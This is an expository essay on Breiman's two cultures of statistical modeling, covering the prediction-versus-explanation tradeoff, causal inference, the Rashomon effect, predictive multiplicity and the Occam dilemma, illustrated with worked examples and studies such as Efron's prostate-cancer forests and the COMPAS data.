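$$E[(Y-\hat f)^2] = \underbrace{E[(Y-f)^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-E[\hat f])^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E[(\hat f-E[\hat f])^2]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

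Bias comes from a model with the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, so that the fitted model matches the theory. A forecaster cares only about the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

Suppose nature follows

$$y = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ all have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Both inputs are real causes of $y$. One analyst fits the correct equation, and another leaves out $x_2$. The omission adds the average of $(0.1x_2)^2$, or 0.01, in squared bias. Keeping $x_2$ means estimating its coefficient from $n$ cases, which adds about $1/n$ of variance. Both analysts pay about another $1/n$ for the coefficient of $x_1$. The expected errors are therefore about $1 + 2/n$ for the correct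 model and $1.01 + 1/n$ for the false one, and they are equal at $n = 100$. With 50 training cases the false model predicts better, by 1.03 to 1.04. With 400 the correct model does, by 1.005 to 1.0125.

An analyst with 50 cases who chose between these models by expected test error would pick the one in which $x_2$ has no effect, even though raising $x_2$ by 10 units would raise $y$ by 1.

Shmueli lists the conditions that favor the false model: noisy data, weak effects, small samples, a narrow range in the omitted variable, and strongly correlated inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ could stand in for most of what $x_2$ contributes, and the false model would predict better in samples of up to about 526 cases. Its coefficient for $x_1$ would then settle near 1.09 instead of 1, overstating the effect of changing $x_1$ alone. Traffic in Los Angeles caused the ozone, but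 its range was so narrow that a forecaster lost almost nothing by omitting it.

The example does little to weaken Breiman's case where data are plentiful, which is where he most wanted to use algorithms. With 10,000 cases the correct model predicts better, and the false one was never far wrong. The argument is more serious in fields with small effects and noisy measurements. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, warn that a biased, psychologically implausible model can often predict better than one closer to the process that generated the data.

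Shmueli's survey supports Breiman. Of 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of these built or tested a predictive model properly. Other researchers took a good fit to old data as proof of predictive power. Ecologists, for example, used $R^2$ to measure how well they could predict communities of forest beetles. Shmueli wants authors to report a model's explanatory and predictive qualities separately, because the gap between them is informative. If a black box predicts much better than the best theory, the theory is probably incomplete.

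### Two ways to split 102 men

Efron returned to the dispute nineteen years later and wrote that Breiman had "turned out to be more prescient than me" about the rise of prediction algorithms. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) distinguishes three tasks, which are predicting new cases, estimating the underlying relation, and attribution, or deciding which individual variables matter. He suspects that the algorithms do so well partly because prediction is the easiest of the three.

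Using a less efficient estimator harms prediction less than estimation. Suppose we have 25 draws from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown center. The median of the draws estimates the center with a squared error 57% larger than the mean's. When both are used to predict a 26th draw, the median's squared error is only 2% larger, because nearly all the error comes from the new draw itself. Attribution is also harder than prediction, because each relevant variable has to be detected individually, whereas a predictor can combine many weak signals. Efron found that in an idealized gene study, if the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction needs about ten times as many relevant genes, while attribution needs a hundred times as many.

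Efron's main example is a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. He randomly divided the men into a training set and a test set of 51 each and grew a random forest. It misclassified one man in the test set, an error of 2%. Boosting, which adds up many very small trees, misclassified two. Over 100 random splits, the forest's error averaged 3.7%.

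He then asked whether the forest had found the genes that matter. He deleted all 348 genes it had used and grew a new forest, which used 364 other genes and made no errors on the test set. He deleted those too, and a third forest made one error. So a gene's use in an accurate forest is poor evidence that the cancer depends on it. This result is a direct counterexample to Breiman's remark about faith in important variables.

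Efron also split the men by ID number, putting the lowest numbers in the training set and the highest in the test set, with the same balance of patients and controls.

| Method | Errors, random split | Errors, split by ID number |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 of 51 (2%) | 12 of 51 (24%) |
| Boosting | 2 of 51 (4%) | 14 of 51 (28%) |

Efron conjectures that the ID numbers may follow the order of enrollment, and that small changes in method crept in as the study went on. With a random split, each test subject would then have neighbors in the training set who went through the same procedures, so the forest could use patterns that last only a few weeks. He found a trend with ID number in the measurements of the healthy men but not in those of the patients.

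Bradley Efron ran a simulation in which he made each of 200 genes distinguish treatment from control only during occasional 30-day episodes. One subject arrived each day for 400 days, alternating between the two groups. A random forest had an error rate of 19% when tested on randomly chosen days, but 45% when tested on the last 80 days, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Efron conjectures that methods which combine many weak signals are more vulnerable to such drift than a traditional model with a few strong variables. One of his examples gives some support for this, though it involves a different problem and different data. A logistic regression predicting the survival of sick newborns had an error rate of 20% in its first year and 22% on babies from the next. On the prostate data, the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few variables, made 13 errors on the random split,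 while the forest made 12 on the harder split.

The lesson is more about the choice of test set than the algorithm. Breiman's ozone project had used the stricter design, testing on the latest years. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the prostate cancer rule with the 2% error rate to a friend.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

Splitting data by date can expose drift, but it would not have exposed the fault in a pneumonia model from the mid-1990s. A large US project was testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance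 that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

The team was also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. According to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

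Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatics a risk of 5% is correct for every past patient and will pass any test on past patients, whether they are split at random or by date. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would send the asthmatics, and 20% of them would die. The model estimates how many asthmatics die under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die without it.

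The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the sign of one weight. They knew ways to repair the networks for asthma too, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care.

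Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues warn against treating even this model's curves as causal, because adding or removing variables would change them. Readability let people see the asthma pattern, but they needed the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to explain it.

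### Causal readings of Breiman

Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) argue in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* that analysts in either of Breiman's two cultures can misread a result as causal, whether or not they have specified a process that generates the data. The pneumonia case supports this. The logistic regression belongs to one culture and the rule learner to the other, and in both models asthma wrongly appears to lower the risk of death.

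Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, changed his mind about the distinction Breiman was drawing. In 2001 he thought Breiman was separating descriptions of data from models of how the data arise, which Pearl would call causal models. After rereading the paper, he concluded in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that both cultures describe data but differ in whether people can interpret the description. On this reading, Breiman was right to want prediction done for its own sake, but he offered little to someone who wants to guide policy.

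Pearl writes $p(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of $y$ among cases where $x$ happens to have some value, and $p(y \mid do(x))$ for its distribution if someone sets $x$ to that value. His proposal is to divide the work between a causal model and a prediction algorithm. Let $t$ be the treatment, and suppose that $z$ contains everything that affects both the choice of treatment and survival. Then

$$p(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z p(y \mid t, z)\,p(z).$$

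The term $p(y \mid t,z)$ is an ordinary prediction, and a random forest can estimate it as well as any other method. But the assumption that $z$ is complete has to come from knowledge of how doctors choose treatments, because the records alone cannot confirm it. The formula also requires data on every kind of patient under every treatment. If all asthmatics go to intensive care, the records contain no asthmatics treated at home, and a better algorithm cannot make up for the missing data.

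Bonvini and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating a causal effect, which they compare loosely to Breiman's cultures. A plug-in estimate is calculated directly from a fitted model. A targeted estimate is designed for the effect itself and corrects for errors that would otherwise carry over from the fitted model. Shmueli's formula shows why this correction can matter. Tuning an algorithm for prediction allows some bias in order to reduce variance, and that bias carries over into a plug-in estimate.

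The statistician Ying Nian Wu replied to Pearl that all models are for prediction, and that a causal model merely predicts for a test distribution different from the training one. Pearl objected that grouping all models together does not help anyone decide which model can answer which question. Both points are sound. An experiment serves as a test set for a causal claim, so Breiman's standard still applies if "new cases" means cases in which someone has made the intervention. But Breiman recommended holding back part of the existing data for testing, and if those data come from ordinary care, the part held back is not experimental either.

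### Norvig, Chomsky and the study of language

The most famous later use of Breiman's paper was in an argument about language. At a 2011 symposium at MIT, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticized researchers who used statistical models to imitate linguistic behavior without trying to understand it. He said they counted approximating unanalyzed data as success, a notion he thought was new in the history of science. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011).

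Norvig classed Chomsky with Breiman's data modelers because he thought Chomsky would keep a simple, elegant model even if it fitted the facts of usage badly. He himself sided with Breiman and accepted a complicated function that predicts well, even though it may look nothing like the true one. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and machine translation all ran on trained probabilistic models. He also revisited Chomsky's best-known example, the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." In 1957 Chomsky had argued that this sentence and the same words in reverse were equally absent from English, so a statistical model would rule out both, although only the first is grammatical. Norvig cited a later statistical model, trained on newspaper text, in which the grammatical order was about 200,000 times more probable.

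That result refutes the claim about what statistical models can do, but it doesn't address Chomsky's main complaint, which was about understanding how people come to know a language. Chomsky also fits poorly in Breiman's data modeling culture, because his grammars assign no probabilities and aren't tested for goodness of fit. They are closer to the scientific theories that Breiman told Cox he didn't object to.

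Norvig won the engineering argument. Efron reported in 2020 that statistical methods had won out in machine translation after decades of competition with methods based on linguistic analysis, and language models now write fluent text in many languages. The disagreement is now about whether these models are evidence about people. Chomsky and two co-authors argued in 2023 that they are not, because they can learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and on versions of English with scrambled or unnatural rules, and the models learned real English more efficiently. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with more languages and found that in most cases the models learned the real and altered versions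 about equally well. Chomsky's claim about learning remains open, but researchers can now test it by experiment.

### Is a language model a data model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It does so one piece at a time, giving the probability of each word or word fragment $w_i$ after the ones before it:

$$P^{\theta}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P^{\theta}(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

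A language model defines a family of probability distributions with parameters $\theta$, which is the general form Helland gives for a statistical model. Training chooses the parameters that make the observed text most probable, which is the classical method of maximum likelihood. Anyone can then sample new text from the fitted distribution, as they could sample data from a data model. Mathematically, a language model therefore belongs in the data-modeling culture, although it has billions of parameters and the models Breiman criticized had only a handful.

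Few people take a language model's word-by-word formula as an account of how text arises. A person who writes a letter has something to tell someone, and may write the end first. The formula is consistent with this, because any distribution over texts can be written in that form, whatever process produced them. Developers make no claim about how people write and judge the model by its predictions on new text and its performance on tasks, so in practice they treat it as an algorithmic model. A base model estimates the distribution of existing text, but developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and after that it no longer estimates the distribution of anything people wrote.

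Breiman's test was whether the analyst is modeling the inside of the box. For language models, the answer depends on the user. Psycholinguists use them as models of people, by checking whether words to which a model assigns low probability take longer to read. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. A psycholinguist who chose the model with the best test score on text would therefore have chosen a worse model of the reader.

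### The turn from inference to prediction

Since Breiman wrote, whole sciences have moved toward the predictive modeling he favored. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers published from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million matching papers. They labeled techniques such as linear and logistic regression "inference" and techniques such as neural networks and boosting "prediction". Predictive techniques have been displacing inferential ones even in health and the social sciences, where researchers traditionally wanted models they could interpret. The researchers see one wave of this shift from 2015 to 2021, when deep learning spread, and another after 2022, when scientists began to rely on commercial models whose training data they cannot inspect.

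The trend is probably real, but the labels reflect the tools used rather than the aims. Breiman's ozone regressions would count as inference, and a random forest that estimates $p(y \mid t,z)$ for a causal study would count as prediction. Such mixed work is common enough that *Statistical modeling: the three cultures* (2020) treats it as a third, hybrid culture, in which machine learning serves causal inference. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, likewise think the frontier has moved from the quality of learning algorithms' predictions to asking "why" and "if" of the algorithms.

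Prediction can be a scientific achievement in its own right. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structures. The objection is to inferring a mechanism from a good prediction. McCormick (2026), in the position paper *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists usually observe proxies for the causes they care about, and that many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same proxies. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these mechanisms. A question about mechanism has an answer only if that answer is the same under every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions.

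McCormick contrasts Gregor Mendel with the believers in miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Mendel inferred hereditary factors from how his plants looked, but he had chosen traits that came in distinct kinds, controlled the crosses, and tested a narrow hypothesis. The miasma theory lasted because it had strong correlations behind it. Foul smells, swamps and sewers did predict outbreaks.

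Large language models add a risk that McCormick calls narrative collapse. A model asked to explain a pattern may give one fluent story when the evidence allows several conflicting ones. Human scientists do this too, and McCormick treats how often current systems do it as an open empirical question. McCormick proposes that anyone who claims a mechanism should state the assumptions that single it out, run a test that could distinguish it from rival explanations, or report the rivals that remain. McCormick accepts complex models when they are accompanied by such assumptions or experiments.

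The miasma theory would have passed some demanding tests. It predicted where disease would occur, and cities that cleared away filth because of it often became healthier, since the filth carried germs as well as smells. It would have failed to predict disease from a well whose water was clear and odorless but contaminated.

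## Many equally accurate models: the Rashomon effect

McCormick notes that much of what nineteenth-century doctors could observe about epidemics fitted both the miasma theory and the germ theory. Breiman thought that data analysts often face a similar problem, because even a single class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

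Researchers now call the tied models a Rashomon set. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models under consideration and $R(h)$ the generalization error, or risk, of a model $h$. The set is

$$\left\{h\in\mathcal{H} : R(h)\le \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}R(h')+\epsilon\right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a difference in error small enough for the analyst to ignore. Nobody knows $R$ exactly, so in practice researchers estimate it from data. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, use a broader definition in which the models must tie on every measure the developer uses to choose between them.

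### Breiman's evidence

Breiman's simplest example was choosing the best five of 30 input variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and he wrote that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. The three equations he gave as an illustration use 14 different variables. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

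Trees and neural networks behaved the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman connected the effect to what he called instability. When many models are about equally accurate, a slight change in the data can lead the analyst to choose one with a very different form. He warned that researchers create this problem when they cut a logistic regression from 15 variables to four, because a slightly different sample may well lead to a different four.

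Breiman's most detailed case concerned 155 hepatitis patients. A Stanford medical researcher had identified four of 19 variables as important for survival. Persi Diaconis and Efron then applied a similar selection procedure to 500 bootstrap samples, and none of the four variables appeared in more than 60% of them. Breiman traced the instability to variables 12 and 17, which are highly correlated. A random forest had an error of 14.3% with either variable alone and did no better with both. A procedure that selects one therefore gains little from adding the other, and which one it selects depends on chance.

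### What can go wrong when models tie

Suppose nature follows

$$y = x_1 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. A second input, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. Both inputs have mean zero and variance 1. A model that predicts $x_1$ has an expected squared error of 1.00, which is all noise. The best linear model that uses only $x_2$ predicts $0.99x_2$, and its error is

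$$1 + (1 - 0.99^2) \approx 1.02.$$

On a test set of 100 cases, the model with the wrong variable would get the better score about one time in four.

Now suppose someone uses the models where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated. The first model's error is still 1.00, but the second's rises to $1 + 1 + 0.99^2$, or about 2.98. No one could predict this increase from the original test scores alone.

Researchers have separate names for several problems that are easy to confuse:

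| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rashomon effect | Different models have nearly the same error | The errors are 1.00 and 1.02 |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally accurate models disagree about individuals | If each model approves everyone with a positive prediction, they disagree about 4.5% of people (for inputs that follow bell curves) |
| Underspecification | Equally accurate models diverge under distribution shift | The errors become 1.00 and 2.98 |
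| Non-identification | No amount of data of the same kind can separate two mechanisms | This would happen if the correlation were exactly 1 |

Ten thousand test cases would almost certainly reveal which model is better if the correlation were 0.99, but even a billion would not if it were 1. McCormick's argument about proxies concerns models that more data cannot tell apart. Suppose an instrument reports a hidden quantity $s$ plus some noise. The same readings would arise if the real quantity were $s^3$ and the instrument took its cube root before the noise was added. Doubling the hidden quantity would double the average reading on the first account but raise it by only 26% on the second. More readings cannot show which account is right unless the scientist knows something about the instrument or can change the hidden quantity directly.

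Even a correct data model can be underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic that exactly followed a standard model, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only this difference. For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of ten days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with a period of two days. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infectious in the first case and under 5% in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

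### Does the argument spare algorithmic models?

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against data models. If equally good equations differ on which variables matter, an analyst who has fitted one of them has no grounds for presenting its result as the truth about nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that algorithmic modelers do not have this problem, because they never claim to describe how the data arose.

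That defense works for someone who wants only forecasts, as Breiman did in the ozone project. But he also used random forests to find out which variables mattered in medical data. Hoadley explained in his comment why this is risky. He had a half-serious "Ping-Pong theorem" that his company and Breiman could go on outdoing each other's models forever. From this he inferred that for any accurate black box in which $x_1$ is important, there is an equally accurate one that leaves $x_1$ out. He didn't prove this, but Efron's prostate cancer forests later gave an example, since deleting every gene that one forest had used did not make the next one less accurate.

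Breiman acknowledged the difficulty in his reply to Efron. If two variables are highly correlated, he wrote, deleting either one will not affect accuracy, but the random forest's measure of importance identifies both. He added that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition. His measure improves on a method that picks one variable and drops the other, but a forest that identifies both $x_1$ and $x_2$ still doesn't show which of them affects $y$. His argument is therefore an equally strong objection to inferring a mechanism from a single algorithmic model.

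The Rashomon effect counts less against a conclusion that holds for the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the good models in a class. Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed measuring how much a variable's importance varies across this set. In the example, some good models rely entirely on $x_1$ and others don't use it at all, so an analyst should draw no conclusion from either extreme. If a variable is important even in the good model that relies on it least, then every good model in that class relies on it.

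### Averaging the models

Breiman's remedy was to combine many competing models. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which researchers bagged logistic regressions, each cut from 15 variables to four. On a test set, the combined model was significantly more accurate than a single four-variable model. It was also more stable, since a small change in the data can replace some of the models without changing their average much. But the combined model no longer has a short list of variables, which was the reason for cutting each regression to four.

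An average also includes the models that will fail when conditions change. An equal mix of the two models in the example has an error of about 1.005 on the original data and about 1.50 once the correlation vanishes. This is much better than 2.98, but worse than the 1.00 available to someone who knew that $x_1$ was the real cause. D'Amour and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. If some of the tied models do badly in new conditions, averaging them all may be worse than carefully choosing one, which requires knowledge beyond the test scores.

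Disagreement between the models in an average can still be a useful warning. In the example, the two models give similar predictions while the correlation holds and very different ones after it vanishes. This is why sets of neural networks are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Training the same network fifty times

In the pneumonia study, both the rule learner and the logistic regression learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because the hospital records supported that pattern. Training another copy of either would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues looked for faults that differ between copies with the same design, training data and test score. They trained each system several times, usually changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then stress-tested the copies on inputs chosen to reveal a particular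 weakness.

They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images. For copies of a larger network trained on far more data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

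Medical systems had the same problem. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks had similar test scores but relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. When the researchers altered these details, two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

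Linear models had the same problem. Many genetic variants fall into highly correlated groups, and a risk score needs only one variant from each group, much as a model can use either $x_1$ or $x_2$. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores for predicting pressure inside the eye by choosing different variants from the groups. The scores were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135.

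These results are compatible with the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found on new ImageNet photographs, because those models differed widely in accuracy and the new photographs closely resembled the old ones. Test accuracy can rank such models even though it is useless for choosing among 50 copies that tie. Changing the seed also explores only a small part of the Rashomon set, so there are more tied models than these experiments found.

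### Measuring disagreement about individuals

Two models can have the same error and make their mistakes on different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, separated this from the general Rashomon effect, since models can also agree about every person and differ only in which variables they use. They proposed two measures. Let $h_0$ be the most accurate model and $S$ the set of models whose error on the $n$ cases is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Then

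$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],$$

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single model would reverse. In an example by Marx and colleagues, 100 people fall into four equal groups, and four linear models each get a different group wrong, so every model has an error of 25%. Switching from one model to another changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%, but the ambiguity is 100% because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model.

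They then used eight data sets on crime and pretrial release in the United States. One covered 5,380 people and came from the news organization ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The best linear model for predicting rearrest had an error of 32.7%. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the best model's prediction. For 44% of people, they found one whose error was at most one percentage point higher. A single such model could reverse 17% of all predictions. The share of people whose predictions could be reversed, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. In a data set on rearrest for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

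The 44% figure is a worst case over every linear model, including many that developers would be unlikely to build. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with ordinary software, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. These results are closer to what a developer might see after trying different settings. The worst-case figures show how weakly the data support many individual predictions.

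Accuracy limits how much the models can disagree. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error plus $\epsilon$. This limit is 66% for the COMPAS data, but it would be 11% if the best model's error were 5%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares models on several medical tasks and finds that those with statistically indistinguishable performance can give conflicting predictions for the same patient. Consistent with the limit, models with more capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate.

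Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complex models do worse on new data, so analysts turn to simpler classes of models, in which a larger share are about equally good. She expects this effect to be weaker in image recognition, where the picture largely determines the right label. The ImageNet experiments partly support her. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, while pairs of the larger, more accurate networks disagreed on 6%. Ties between models are therefore less of a problem at high accuracy, but they still occur.

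### Language models and their explanations

D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch. They then used each copy to train 20 models to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they linked occupations with gender. The correlation between these links and the share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, and it was largely unrelated to a model's accuracy. The training data therefore did not determine how much the models relied on gender stereotypes.

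On a separate test of stereotypes, the scores of the five original copies spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in design, size and training data. A bias score for one copy is thus weak evidence about other copies of the same design, which also matters to auditors. Few developers can afford to repeat the experiment with a large language model, so one trained copy is often the only evidence available.

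*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the problem to explanations. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, because another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. The paper proposes restricting the set during training instead of explaining whichever model results. Its argument is strong against using a model's workings as evidence about the world or other models, but weaker against explaining a model already in use, because a person affected by its decisions wants to know how that particular model works.

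*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of such conflicts outside language. The researchers trained 100 tree-based models to connect a car's action, such as slowing down, with the object that caused it. The models' performance differed by no more than 2%. They also trained 116 neural networks on the same driving scenes and kept the 32 that did best. They then compared which features each model relied on and found significant disagreement. They suggest that the disagreement comes from the problem and not just from the type of model. This is plausible because it appeared in two very different types, although the method used to score the features may also have contributed.

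One trained language model can also give inconsistent answers when the prompt changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls this prompt multiplicity, and distinguishes consistency from correctness. It differs from the Rashomon effect, which involves multiple models.

### Is an arbitrary choice of model unfair?

Suppose two loan models are equally accurate, but one rejects an applicant whom the other would accept. The bank uses the model that rejects the applicant because its random seed happened to produce that one. It can tell the applicant how the model reached its decision, but it has no good reason for using that model instead of the other. Marx and colleagues think that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest its predictions.

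A defender of the bank could answer that every rule with a cutoff treats some nearly identical people differently, and that a lottery between equally good applicants is also arbitrary but not obviously unfair. The comparison with a lottery is better when lenders choose their models independently, because an applicant rejected by one bank may be approved by another. If every bank uses the same model, they all reject the same person. Ganesh and colleagues call this homogenization and trace it to developers who adopt popular models and settings out of convention. They note that deliberate randomness can sometimes reduce the harm. Randomness would not help a patient, who needs the correct diagnosis rather than an equal chance of getting one. When good models disagree about a diagnosis, that is a reason to order another test.

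Other researchers see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a developer can choose the fairest or simplest of many equally accurate models. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. The BERT experiment supports the claim about fairness, since some copies relied much less on gender than others with similar accuracy. In a preliminary experiment on kidney injury, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the training data, and the new network predicted just as well on the ordinary test.

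Developers can choose among the models without losing accuracy only if the models are equally accurate. In the COMPAS data, one more percentage point of error means about 54 more people get a wrong prediction. A developer who searches through many models for one that looks fair may also pick one that did well on the test set by chance, which is a version of Hoadley's objection to tuning.

A fairness criterion can also leave many models nearly tied. Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 models within 1% of the best on that criterion. They therefore want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as they report test error. Decision-makers could then give a favorable prediction to everyone for whom the models' predictions conflict, or decide not to use a model at all. The first policy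 would cover 44% of the people in the COMPAS data.

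## Whether accuracy requires complexity: the Occam dilemma

Breiman wrote that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction, and that the most accurate predictors are too complex to understand. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, which people usually take to mean that simpler is better. He did not expect that a developer choosing among many equally accurate models would often find a simple one. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterward.

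### Breiman's grades for trees and forests

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability. His example came from a late-1970s study of delays in criminal cases. He grew a large tree on Colorado's court records to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing, and explained it to the state's judges. One of its splits was on whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't comment on this, but as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood the tree at once, but had also read blame into it, when a court can be slow because it has too few staff.

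For prediction, Breiman gave trees a B. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He based the prediction grades on ten data sets. For the five small ones, he held out a random 10% of the cases, fitted both models to the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with their own test sets. These are six of the ten:

| Data set | Single tree's error | Forest's error | Share of errors removed |
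|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| ZIP Code digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

Breiman also compared the forest with 18 classifiers from an earlier project, on four of the larger data sets. The forest ranked first on all four. The next best classifier had an average rank of 7.3, so no rival did well on every set.

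The gains are very uneven, and chance in the outcomes is a likely reason. The shape of a printed letter nearly always determines which letter it is, so most errors are the model's fault and a better model can remove them. Two people with the same eight medical measurements may differ in whether they have diabetes, and no model can be right about both. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share $e$ of cases if outcomes followed a fixed rule, and that chance then reverses each outcome with probability $\rho$. The model's error becomes

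$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)e.$$

Suppose a simple model has $e = 10\%$ and a complex one has $e = 2\%$. Without noise, the complex model removes 80% of the simple one's errors. With $\rho = 30\%$, the error rates rise to 34.0% and 30.8%, so the complex model removes only 9% of the simple one's errors.

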